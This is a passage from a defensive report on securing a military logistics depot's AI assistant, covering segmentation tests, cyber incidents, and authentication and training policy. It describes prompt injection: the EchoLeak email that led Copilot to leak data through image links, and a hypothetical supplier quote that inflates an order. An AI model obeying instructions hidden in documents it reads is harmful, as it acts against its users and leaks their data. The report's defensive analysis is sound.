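Segmentation slows an attacker down, and the connections it blocks may help defenders detect the intruder sooner. In Bishop Fox's 100-machine networks, the attack took half an hour in the flat network and 4 hours and 45 minutes in the most divided one. A depot that needed two hours to detect and stop an intruder would have been too late in the first but in time in the second. If its staff read the firewall logs only once a day, they could easily be too late in both.

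The attack times from Zero Energy suggest that a network may need constant supervision, including overnight and at weekends, because a language model keeps working after staff go home. An attack of 15.4 hours that began when the depot's office closed at 5 p.m. would finish at about 8:24 the next morning. Even GPT-6 Astra's median attack of 42.6 hours would fit between Friday evening and Monday morning. The depot's network differs from Zero Energy, so attacks on it could take more or less time.

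Delay also hinders an automated attacker less than it hinders a human team. If segmentation raised the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack by the same factor of 9.5 that Bishop Fox measured for time, the median would rise from $168 to about $1,600, which would not deter a foreign government. An attacker could also run several copies of the model at once against different depots.

Some evidence about detection is encouraging. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but scored almost the same on Irregular's evasion tests (52% compared with 51%). These were short, isolated tasks, so the scores do not measure how often a security team would catch the model during a long attack. AISI's ranges can't yet measure this either if a model faces no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

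*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test in which a CISA red team attacked an infrastructure operator, with its permission, to find weaknesses. The team moved through the operator's DMZ, a buffer network, took full control of the system that manages its accounts and computers, and got into several sensitive business systems. The operator had found evidence of the team's first activity. The DMZ also gave its defenders a place to see the attack, but they lost that benefit by not acting promptly on the malicious traffic passing through it.

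CISA (2024) described another assessment, of a federal civilian organization, in which a network boundary stopped only one of two lines of attack. The red team took over one part of the network but lacked the credentials to move from it into the Windows part. In a parallel effort, the team got into the Windows part by phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) and found unsecured administrator credentials that let it move freely. It then used the organization's trusted links to partners to enter an outside organization's network. The defenders never detected the team during the first phase. The depot has similar links to its suppliers, so an undetected intruder could reach their networks too.

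These two assessments, which CISA published for their lessons, can't show how often defenders fail, but they do show why the experiments with language models need a security team on duty. Bishop Fox used human attackers to compare networks, while AISI compared models on one network. Testers could measure how much segmentation slows a current model by running it on a flat and a segmented copy of the same network, first without defenders and then with them. They would also need to count the attacks that the defenders stopped, because a delay is useful only if it changes the outcome.

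The depot could respond faster by letting software disconnect any machine that suddenly makes many forbidden connection attempts. A false alarm in the office would interrupt one clerk's work, but in warehouse automation it could leave a crane that is carrying a load without instructions. The managers would need to make sure the crane could stop safely on its own before they let software disconnect its controller.

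## Incidents in logistics, infrastructure and deployed language models

The attacks on simulated networks took hours, but intruders have sometimes stayed in real networks for years. Public accounts of these intrusions also cover what a cyber range can't test, such as who noticed the intrusion, what the damage cost and whether anyone warned the organizations that depended on the victim. The best-documented attacks on logistics and infrastructure involved no language model, and the best-known flaw in a deployed assistant was in ordinary office software.

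### Intrusions at Transcom's contractors

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* (2014) examined how much Transcom knew about attacks on the companies that carry its troops and cargo. The committee identified about 50 intrusions or other cyber events at these contractors between June 2012 and May 2013. The "other events" were incidents the FBI thought serious enough to warn the victim about, whether or not anyone had confirmed that they succeeded. At least 20 were successful intrusions by sophisticated groups of the kind that governments often support. The report attributes all of these intrusions to China, and Transcom had learned of only two of them.

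Poor communication explains this gap better than poor detection, because the FBI or a defense agency knew about nearly all of the 20. Transcom did not give the FBI a list of the contractors it wanted to hear about until January 2014, when the inquiry was almost over. That list named about 80 companies without marking the critical ones.

Transcom had also required contractors to report certain incidents since 2010, but by August 2013 it had received only two reports. The requirement covered only networks that held or carried defense data at the time of the intrusion. The committee explained in a press release, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, that some airlines do little or no military work until a crisis. Such an airline would therefore have no duty to tell Transcom about a peacetime intrusion into its network.

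In 2010 the intruders stole flight details and passwords from a contractor in the reserve fleet of civilian aircraft, and in 2012 they compromised several systems aboard a commercial ship under contract to Transcom. One of their methods was deceptive email, which the Chinese military sent to logistics companies in 2013. They had little need to enter a secret network, because more than 90% of deployment and distribution transactions ran on unclassified systems, by the estimate of Transcom's commander. The committee investigated who knew about the intrusions, so its work is much better evidence about reporting than about how the victims had divided their networks or what they lost.

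The committee also asked 11 contractors about intrusions in the first half of 2013. Eight were not aware of any, and the other three listed 32 between them, including 11 by state-linked groups. The committee noted that the eight might have had intruders without knowing it. The other three may have been more attractive targets or better at detecting intrusions.

### NotPetya at Maersk

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware stopped much of Maersk, the world's largest container shipping company. Maersk (2017) told investors that the malware had entered through software used to file taxes in Ukraine. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study that draws heavily on reporting by WIRED, traces the infection to a computer in Odesa. Hackers believed to work for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had hidden the malware in the tax software's updates. Maersk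 was not their main target, but it was exposed because it used a trusted supplier's software to file mandatory tax returns.

The malware spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows file sharing that many companies had not patched, and by collecting passwords from the memory of infected machines and using them to log in to others. The second method worked even on patched machines, so a boundary inside the network might have stopped the malware where updates alone could not. Maersk's IT executives had already warned of "insufficient network segmentation", according to Steinberg and colleagues. Staff had planned and budgeted a redesign, but the company never carried it out because the improvements did not count toward the executives' pay.

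NotPetya paralyzed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and nearly two months to recover completely. The malware also destroyed almost all of the roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that map the network and control who may use which system. Each was supposed to serve as a backup for the others, and nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected its office from the network before the malware reached it.

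Maersk expected the attack to cost $200–300 million. Jim Snabe, one of the company's leaders, later put the cost at $250–300 million, and some staff reportedly thought even that was too low. These figures exclude the losses of truckers and manufacturers who were waiting for containers.

Maersk also told investors that the damage was mainly limited to its container businesses and that it never lost control of its ships. Steinberg and colleagues write that the malware ran throughout its global operations. Both accounts may be right, since Maersk then also owned oil, drilling and tanker businesses, but neither shows whether internal boundaries protected those businesses or the malware simply didn't reach them. Maersk caused some of the disruption itself by shutting down several systems as a precaution.

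Neither account reports damage to the cranes. The crane operators stopped because the terminals had lost their computers, and nobody could easily tell where each container should go next. A depot with perfectly isolated crane controllers could halt in the same way if it lost its stock and transport records. It would also need a way to work without those records, as Maersk's employees did when they took bookings on paper, WhatsApp and Gmail.

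### Volt Typhoon's access to US infrastructure

NotPetya was obvious within minutes, but Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, stayed hidden, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint warning with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in four other countries. The group had entered the IT networks of multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some were on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific that hosts major military bases. Others were small, had limited security and served larger organizations.

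The group typically entered through flaws in internet-facing equipment, such as routers and firewalls. It then obtained an administrator's password and used it to copy the database of all the organization's accounts, which let it log in as an employee. It used tools already installed on the machines, deleted selected log entries and, in some cases, may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. Such an intruder might cause few of the blocked connections that filled the logs in Bishop Fox's test.

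The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case it moved from IT to a control system and could have reached a second. In other cases, passwords from the stolen account database also worked on OT systems. Separate accounts for IT and OT, as Chen and colleagues proposed, would remove this weakness.

CISA and its US partners concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt OT in a crisis or conflict. They inferred this intent from the group's choice of targets and from how little it did once inside. A group that is waiting for a war has no need to hurry, which gives defenders more chances to find it, but only if they look for unusual behavior in employees' accounts as well as for malware.

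### An inspection that found no intruder

In July 2025, CISA (2025) published the results of a search for intruders that it and the US Coast Guard had conducted at a critical infrastructure organization, at the organization's invitation. They found no evidence of an intruder, but they found that someone with an ordinary user account on an office computer could connect directly to the zone containing the supervisory control systems. The few machines that the organization had designated as guarded gateways to that zone lacked the extra security and monitoring that a gateway needs.

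The inspectors also found scripts on workstations with plaintext passwords for administrator accounts shared by many machines. With the organization's permission, they used one of these accounts to log in to a workstation and then to move from it to another. An open connection to the control zone is the kind of access from which Zhou and colleagues' agents began their attacks on industrial controllers, though it does not by itself give control of a pump or a crane.

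The finding that no intruder was present is the weakest of these. Workstations did not send their logs to the central system, and the organization did not keep logs long enough to study past activity. CISA therefore could not check for every technique on its list, including misuse of valid accounts, Volt Typhoon's usual method. The case also covers only one organization, although several of the findings matched what the Coast Guard had seen in similar inspections elsewhere.

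### Russian intelligence and aid to Ukraine

The real incident closest to the depot's situation is a campaign against companies that move aid to Ukraine. NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), which agencies from 11 countries signed, attributes the campaign to a GRU unit known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. Since 2022 the unit had targeted dozens of organizations in air, sea and rail transport, in at least 13 countries.

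The attacker got in by guessing passwords, sending deceptive emails and exploiting known flaws in email and other software. Once inside, it looked for the people who coordinated transport and for the victim's business partners, then used those relationships to try to enter the partners' networks. It changed mailbox permissions to keep collecting email. The collection could go undetected for a long time because the attacker copied new messages only at intervals, over legitimate connections and from network addresses near the victim.

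The unit pursued accounts containing details of aid shipments: the sender and recipient, the train, ship or plane number, the route, the container numbers and the contents. It also tried to track the shipments through internet-connected cameras. In a sample of attempts against more than 10,000 cameras, 81% were in Ukraine and most of the rest were in neighboring countries. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many cameras the unit gained access to.

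A boundary between IT and OT would have done little against this campaign, because the valuable information was in email and planning systems. An assistant that could search those systems would have let an attacker get the same details with one login. The GRU unit also often sent its deceptive emails from compromised accounts, so a false quote sent from an honest supplier's account is a realistic danger.

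The damage is harder to establish than Maersk's. The victims lost information, and measuring the military harm would require showing that Russia used that information to attack or delay a particular shipment.

The targeting has continued, as the agencies expected. In July 2026 ta3's *Ruskí hackeri útočili na logistiku a štátne inštitúcie* (2026), a Slovak news report, described a long Russian campaign in 2025 against Western logistics firms and other supporters of Ukraine, part of which ran through compromised equipment in Slovakia. In October, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign* that the security company Symantec had traced new intrusions to the same GRU-linked group. The victims included a naval shipbuilder and a maker of military aircraft engines. At the shipbuilder, an employee had opened a Word document sent as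 an email attachment, one of the oldest methods of attack.

### Base freezers and a medical supplier

In late August 2026, freezers failed at grocery stores on US military bases and food spoiled. Two months later, Satter, Vicens and Stewart (2026) reported for Reuters in *Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say* that the Pentagon suspected a hack. Parry (2026) reported in *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* that at least six bases were affected within days of each other. At one of them, someone appeared to have altered the freezer controls overnight. A unit of US Cyber Command joined the investigation, and Army investigators were working with the French police because cyberattacks had recently disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets.

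Officials have not publicly established the cause, whether anyone acted deliberately or, if so, who. A remote maintenance link or supplier shared by the bases could explain the simultaneous failures, but so could an ordinary software fault. If it was an attack, it targeted OT that few people would have considered part of a military supply network.

The attack on the medical device company Stryker is better established. In the weeks after Operation Epic Fury began, GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Using AI to Protect Supply Chains* reported that a major cyberattack linked to an Iran-associated group had disrupted the company's operations. The attack came amid warnings that Iran would try to hinder US forces through their suppliers, although Stryker is not part of the military transport system.

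### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. An attacker could exploit it just by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The instructions were worded as if for a human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.

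If the recipient of the attacker's email later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents. It would then follow the instructions in the email and put confidential information in the web address of an image. The recipient's browser would request the image, sending the information to the attacker without the recipient clicking on anything.

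Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, but it showed that an injection attack could succeed in a widely sold product, including the final step of extracting data. The injection experiments had mostly shown this in test environments.

It is also a clear case of Hardy's confused deputy, since Copilot used the recipient's access on the attacker's behalf. The company or Microsoft allowed every connection in the chain. The damage was limited to what Copilot could read for that user. The same attack would expose less data through a depot clerk whose assistant can search only quotes and stock records than through a planner whose assistant can also search sailing dates.

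### A break-in through an AI company's supplier

Attackers can also reach an AI company through its ordinary business software. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders had not reached its models' weights, its source code or customers' conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

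The agents got in through a supplier's product, as at Maersk, not through the company's language model. A boundary between the business systems and the models may have stopped them from going further, or they may not have tried. The exposed account details also matter to a depot that rents a model, because someone could use them to write the depot a convincing email in the provider's name.

### Attackers who use language models

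Criminals and governments have also used models to break into networks that may contain no AI. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure, and appeared to have compromised major telecommunications providers. In the same report, it described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort them.

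That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The group broke into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. The models that completed AISI's hardest cyber range a year later were far more capable than the Claude model used in the campaign.

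In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within a few weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and management pages left open to the internet rather than new flaws. Anyone who controls a firewall can change its rules to let traffic into the network it protects. Amazon also found that the attacker tended to give up on well-defended networks and look for easier ones.

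These accounts come from companies that monitor their own services, so they would not include an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines.

### Whether the two threats have met in public

An outsider could combine the two threats by using an assistant's access to read or change military logistics records. The table compares the main cases by what they share with such an attack.

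| Case | Logistics or infrastructure affected | Language model was the way in | Attacker used a language model | Hostile attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcom's contractors, 2012–2013 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Volt Typhoon, to 2024 | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| GRU campaign, 2022–2025 | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes |
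| Base freezers, 2026 | Yes | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No, researchers |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No, researchers |
| Vietnamese infrastructure, 2025 | Yes | None reported | Yes | Yes |

In none of these incidents is an attacker known to have entered a military logistics system through a language model. The list is not exhaustive, so such a case may exist, whether public or secret. The Vietnamese case comes closest to combining the two threats, but there the attacker used a language model as a tool rather than exploiting one the victim had deployed.

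In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military building resilience against emerging OPSEC risks from automated surveillance networks* (2026), anonymous Transcom officials said that commercial cameras and license plate readers can reveal when units are moving. One added that frontier models help adversaries exploit such data on a larger scale than before. Adversaries can do this without breaking into a military network. The problem is the same as with the harmless-looking fuel order and sailing date, except that the adversary would supply both the data and the model.

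Each part of a combined attack is publicly known. The GRU has broken into the mailboxes of logistics companies, EchoLeak showed that an email could make an assistant act against its user's interests, and the US military has connected language models to transport data. An attacker could plausibly combine these elements, but the examples don't establish how likely that is, because the attacker would also need a particular assistant with the right access and a model that follows the instructions in the email.

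No combined attack appears among these cases, possibly because large-scale military use of language models is new. GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025. Attackers may also not have needed such an attack while guessed passwords and Word attachments still worked. If so, prompt injection could become more attractive as organizations close the easier routes. A combined attack may also have happened without anyone recognizing it.

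### Limits of the incident record

Much of the missing evidence is secret. When asked about the freezers, a Defense Department official told Parry that the department does not comment on ongoing investigations. Symantec withheld the names and countries of the GRU's recent victims. The Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security told GovCIO Media & Research that it would use "tools and techniques not in the public domain". There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but it means outsiders can't tell which defenses worked.

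Incidents become public when someone has a reason to disclose them. Government agencies publish warnings when they want other organizations to act, security companies publish discoveries that show their skill, and a listed company such as Maersk has to tell its investors about large losses. A small contractor that loses a week of work to an intrusion may tell nobody. Published cases are therefore disproportionately large, expensive and instructive, and counting them is a poor way to estimate how often attacks occur.

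The Senate's survey and the sparse logs CISA found in its inspection suggest that other attacks go unnoticed. An attack through an assistant could be especially hard to recognize. If a false line in a quote led the depot to order the wrong fuel pump, the records would show an authorized clerk approving an ordinary order, and the staff would probably blame a typing error.

Successful defenses leave almost no public trace, which is the most serious gap in the evidence for judging segmentation. Suppose intruders compromise one machine at each of 1,000 depots, 900 with segmented networks and 100 without. Suppose also that they spread widely in 20% of the segmented networks and 80% of the unsegmented ones, and that only the widespread attacks become public. The public would then learn of 180 incidents at segmented depots and 80 at unsegmented ones. Because the 740 contained attacks would be missing,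 segmentation would look useless or even harmful, although it had cut the risk of an intruder spreading widely by three-quarters.

Case studies can also overstate the role of weak segmentation. Investigators of a disaster will often find it, as they did at Maersk, but many companies with equally weak segmentation had no disaster that year. Steinberg and colleagues argue that separate networks would have contained much of NotPetya's damage. The way the malware spread and the survival of a server in Ghana make this plausible, but nobody can rerun the attack on a segmented Maersk network. Incidents are good evidence that a route exists and that someone has used it. To measure how much a boundary reduces the risk, researchers also need data on contained attacks, or experiments like Bishop Fox's that change only the boundary.

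The depot's managers can keep a better record than the public one by having the software store, for each order, which documents the assistant read, what it drafted and who approved it. When the wrong pump arrived, staff could trace the part number back to the supplier's quote, check what else that supplier had sent and warn other depots that buy from it.

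## Who may use the model: authentication, permissions and training

The depot needs to know who is using its assistant, because a record of which clerk approved an order is useful to an investigator only if that clerk really approved it. It also has to decide what each user may see and do, and find out whether users can tell when the assistant is wrong. Login systems can establish identity very reliably and permissions can limit access precisely, but the evidence that training improves people's judgment is much weaker.

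### Logging in

People can prove who they are with something they know (such as a password), something they have (a card or phone) or a physical feature (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication requires at least two of these. The US military's common access card is a smart card that works only with a PIN, so a thief needs both. To log someone in, the server sends the card a random number, and the card's chip signs it with a secret key. Because the key never leaves the chip, a fake login page can't collect it as it could a password. According to an article on Joint Base San Antonio's website, GenAI.mil admits only people who have the card and are on the department's unclassified network.

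Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated how well the method protects the accounts that organizations give their staff. Microsoft specialists reviewed accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They confirmed 1,525 compromises with multi-factor authentication and 15,195 without it. The researchers then divided each number by the estimated share of all compromises that the reviews had caught, about 2.6% and 0.2%. This gave compromise rates of 0.0079% and 1.0071% across all accounts, so

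risk reduction = 1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%

Much of this result depends on the scaling, which turns a 10-fold difference in reviewed compromises into a roughly 120-fold difference in estimated totals.

A second sample gave more direct evidence. It contained 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication where attackers had tried to use leaked passwords. The extra factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Microsoft's authenticator app failed just under 1% of the time, compared with 1.66% for text messages.

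The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service, and they did not assign the protection at random, so organizations that turn it on may also be more careful in other ways. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. The last figure is the most relevant to logistics because the GRU unit that tracked aid to Ukraine chose its victims carefully. A login check also can't stop an intruder who takes over the clerk's computer after login.

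### Permissions for people and documents

The simplest way to manage permissions is by role. Every clerk at a depot gets the clerk role, which lets them read stock records and order parts up to a spending limit. Attribute-based permissions instead apply rules to facts about the user, the data and the circumstances. A rule might let users read a stock record only if they work at the depot that holds the stock and are using a government computer. These rules are more precise, but they fail if nobody updates the facts. A clerk who moves to another depot keeps the old access until someone changes the personnel record.

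The assistant needs permissions of its own, and the depot has to combine them with the clerk's. The safest rule allows only what the clerk, the assistant and the current task all permit:

allowed actions = clerk's permissions ∩ assistant's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant for a stock check. The clerk may read stock records and place orders. The assistant may read stock records and quotes, and draft orders. The task permits only reading stock records. The assistant can then read stock records, which all three allow, and do nothing else. If the software checked only the assistant's permissions, any user could read whatever the assistant could.

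An assistant usually finds documents through a searchable index, which doesn't automatically keep the originals' access restrictions. Before the model sees the search results, the software should remove every document that the user isn't allowed to read. Telling the model to keep a document secret is much weaker protection, because a cleverly worded question may draw out the contents. The software should also check the current permissions on the original. Otherwise, if a planner restricts a document on Monday and the index updates on Friday, the assistant can reveal it for four days.

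A platform approved for sensitive data still needs rules about which users may see which information. *Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda's article for Air Force lawyers, gives the example of prosecutors and defense lawyers in the same service who work on the same case. Both may use a system approved for controlled unclassified information, but neither should see the other's prompts. The article points to CalibrateAI, an Army contracting pilot whose access controls the Army can adjust to protect information that only some users need to know. The depot has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a mechanic who asks the assistant about a part does not need to see suppliers' confidential prices.

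### Separate identities for agents

If the assistant logs in to the ordering system as the clerk, the log attributes everything it does to the clerk. If several agents share one account, the log can't show which of them placed an order, and disabling the account stops them all. The depot can avoid both problems by giving each agent its own account, with a named owner and an expiry date. The log should record both the agent and the person it was acting for. If an agent starts placing strange orders, staff can then disable that agent alone and list everything it has done.

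An agent has no phone or fingerprint, so it must prove its identity with a key stored on a computer. A depot can make a stolen key less useful by issuing keys that expire within minutes. Each agent also needs a named owner, because service members change posts regularly and an agent may keep running after the person who built it has left. This could become a large problem on GenAI.mil, where personnel have already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. But an identity mostly helps after something has gone wrong, and it can't prevent an authorized agent's first bad order.

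### One request at the depot

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant how many fuel pumps are in stock, learns that there are none and asks it to draft an order. The table shows what the software should check at each step.

| Point of control | What the software checks | What it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Card, PIN and computer | A login with a stolen password and no card |
| Assistant | Its own key, and whether this clerk and task may use the tool it wants | Opening the email tool during a stock check |
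| Stock database | Whether both the clerk and the assistant may read these records | A request for another depot's stock |
| Order | Whether the clerk may buy this part at this price, and has approved this exact version | An order above the clerk's limit, or one that changed after approval |

Suppose a supplier's quote contains an instruction to order 40 pumps instead of the four that the mechanics requested. The assistant reads the quote and drafts an order for 40, and the clerk approves it without noticing the wrong quantity. The order passes every check in the table because the clerk's card is genuine, the assistant's key is valid, and 40 pumps cost less than the clerk's limit. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the software checked whether the clerk was allowed to order 40 pumps but not whether the clerk wanted to.

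Permissions still limit the damage. The same instruction would fail during a stock check, which does not permit orders, and the spending limit caps the cost of any one order. Ordinary software could also compare the quantity with the mechanics' requests. Without that comparison, the only remaining protection is the clerk's attention.

### Training and judgment

The closest large experiment on whether training makes people more alert to false messages tested phishing training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight months of simulated attacks on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees who clicked on a false link saw only an error page if they were in the control group, and a training page if they were in one of the other four.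 The training pages were either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email the employee had just fallen for.

The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago. One reason may be that people barely looked at the training pages. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. People who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later link, but Ho and colleagues caution that the people who finish may already be more careful.

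The wording of the email mattered far more. HR Dive reported that 1.8% of employees clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked one to a fake update to the vacation policy. More than half of the employees clicked at least one link during the study.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. In a year-long program at an organization with more than 1,300 employees, susceptibility to phishing fell by 52% within six to eight months. The monthly rate started at 8.5%, reached a low of 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. But the rate may have fallen because the later emails were easier to spot. Ho and colleagues make this criticism of earlier studies that lacked an untrained comparison group, and results varied widely between their own emails, which shows how large this effect could be.

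These results are only indirect evidence about the depot, because clicking on a link differs from approving an order. But both tasks require someone to notice a rare false message among many genuine ones. A well-written false quote would resemble the vacation email more than the password email, because it would look like ordinary business. The San Diego researchers recommended technical measures instead, such as two-factor login and password managers that work only on the correct website. The depot's catalog check is a similar measure for part numbers.

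The evidence on how far military users rely on a model's answers is mostly officials' impressions. In July 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that defense and NASA officials had seen users who don't understand how these systems produce results and can feel "a false sense of certainty" about them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* quotes an expert who also warned of overconfidence. Semper Admin Portal's guide for Marines, *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, lists treating the model's output as authoritative among users' common errors. None of these sources measures how often users accept a wrong answer.

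A more accurate model could make clerks less likely to catch a false draft. If a clerk approves 40 drafts a day and one in 2,000 is false, the clerk will see a false one about every 50 working days. After weeks of correct drafts, the clerk has good reason to trust the next one. Managers could measure the effect by planting wrong part numbers in practice drafts and counting how many the clerks catch. They could also test whether clerks catch more when they see the supplier's original quote beside the draft than when they see only the draft.

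### What people tell a chatbot

Users can also cause harm by disclosing too much in what they type. Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, cites peer-reviewed research that found people often disclose more to conversational systems than to other people or to questionnaires. The effect was strongest when the system seemed anonymous, nonjudgmental or safe. GenAI.mil is not anonymous, so the effect there may be smaller.

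Military users are also tempted to disclose too much because a model gives better answers when it has more context. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who runs the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, said in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) that people naturally paste in planning details, internal emails and tactics. DeLaCerda sees the same temptation among lawyers and adds that removing the sensitive facts first often makes the answer useless.

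Even security experts may be tempted to use public AI tools for work. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, used the public version of ChatGPT for work in the summer of 2025 under a temporary exception to the agency's block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). ITPro covered the incident in *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*, which also cites a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 49% of workers admitted using AI tools at work without approval. The employer's permissions and logs don't cover such tools.

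### The rules for GenAI.mil users

The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) opened GenAI.mil in January to all Marines, civilian staff and contractors using government equipment. The order required users to verify any output before using it officially and made them accountable for what they produced with the system. It allowed controlled unclassified information but barred classified, personal and health information. It pointed users to self-help material for training.

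The data rules have since loosened, and as of November 29 the platform may process 36 categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers and biometrics, according to Semper Admin Portal. The list includes "medical information", but protected health information, such as medical records, remains forbidden. Users must make this distinction themselves each time they upload a file.

In May, the Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) required every Marine to take a one-time, 45-minute online course by December 31. The course emphasizes awareness over technical skill, and its stated aim is to motivate Marines to keep experimenting with AI in a "risk-informed" way. Marines could therefore use the platform for most of a year before they had to take the course. The platform requires users to authenticate, but neither order mentions a test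 of whether they can catch a model's errors.

General security training has become less frequent over the same period. The U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Privacy and Cybersecurity Training Frequency* (2026) requires cybersecurity training once every five years. The U.S. Navy's *Modification to NAVADMIN 084/26* (2026) changed the interval for sailors from one year to three, while civilians and contractors must still train every year. The San Diego results suggest that these cuts may do little harm, since recent annual training made no measurable difference there. They don't show that users can do without training in checking a model's work.

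The department as a whole is still deciding on a minimum level of AI training. On December 7, a year after the platform opened, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that a Pentagon training board was working on "very basic" requirements.

### The dispute over mass access

Cody argues that wide adoption is a weakness because more users mean more login credentials, stored projects and software connections to defend. Cody also argues that convenience gradually makes users less cautious, and doubts that training can prevent this. Cody describes a plausible process but doesn't measure it, and acknowledges that the rollout has not yet led to a catastrophic breach.

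The department's case for wide access is mainly about speed. At the launch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told personnel that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). There is also a security argument, since some personnel had already been using commercial models for this work and an approved platform at least keeps their data on government systems.

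When asked about mistakes, Michael said there is "risk in everything", but that the platform has guardrails and clearly written policies. He said 50,000 people had signed up for training, with more on a waiting list. That was about 3% of the 1.5 million users he reported. He compared the rules to those for a web browser, which people can also misuse, and said AI was "not that different".

The comparison with a web browser works for disclosure, since someone can paste a secret into a web form as easily as into a chat window. It works less well for prompt injection, because an agent that reads a supplier's quote may follow instructions hidden in it and use the clerk's other accounts, which a browser does not normally do.

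The department's other replies concern where the data goes. NOTUS asked whether personnel could use the tools for purposes such as targeting (*Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*). An official answered that the tools are certified for Impact Level 5, but did not address the specific uses. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that data entered on the platform stays in its environment and does not train the models. This answers a worry several users raised at the launch, but it doesn't control what one authorized user can find out about another's work.

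The department also has few people to examine such questions. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, according to NOTUS.

The department could give everyone a chat tool and reserve connected agents for people who have shown that they can supervise them, although both sides tend to treat access as a single decision. Someone drafting a memo would still get most of the benefit, and staff would have less reason to use public chatbots. Fewer people would have access to the riskiest connections. But adoption would be slower in jobs like the depot clerk's, where much of the value comes from those connections.

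### When unclassified facts reveal a secret

A user can follow all these rules and still get classified information from a model. Defense officials told GAO that a model could combine unclassified facts from its training data and unintentionally output classified information. GAO reported this as a concern but did not describe a case. An assistant could do the same with documents it retrieves but was not trained on, for example by combining a fuel order, a stock transfer and a sailing date.

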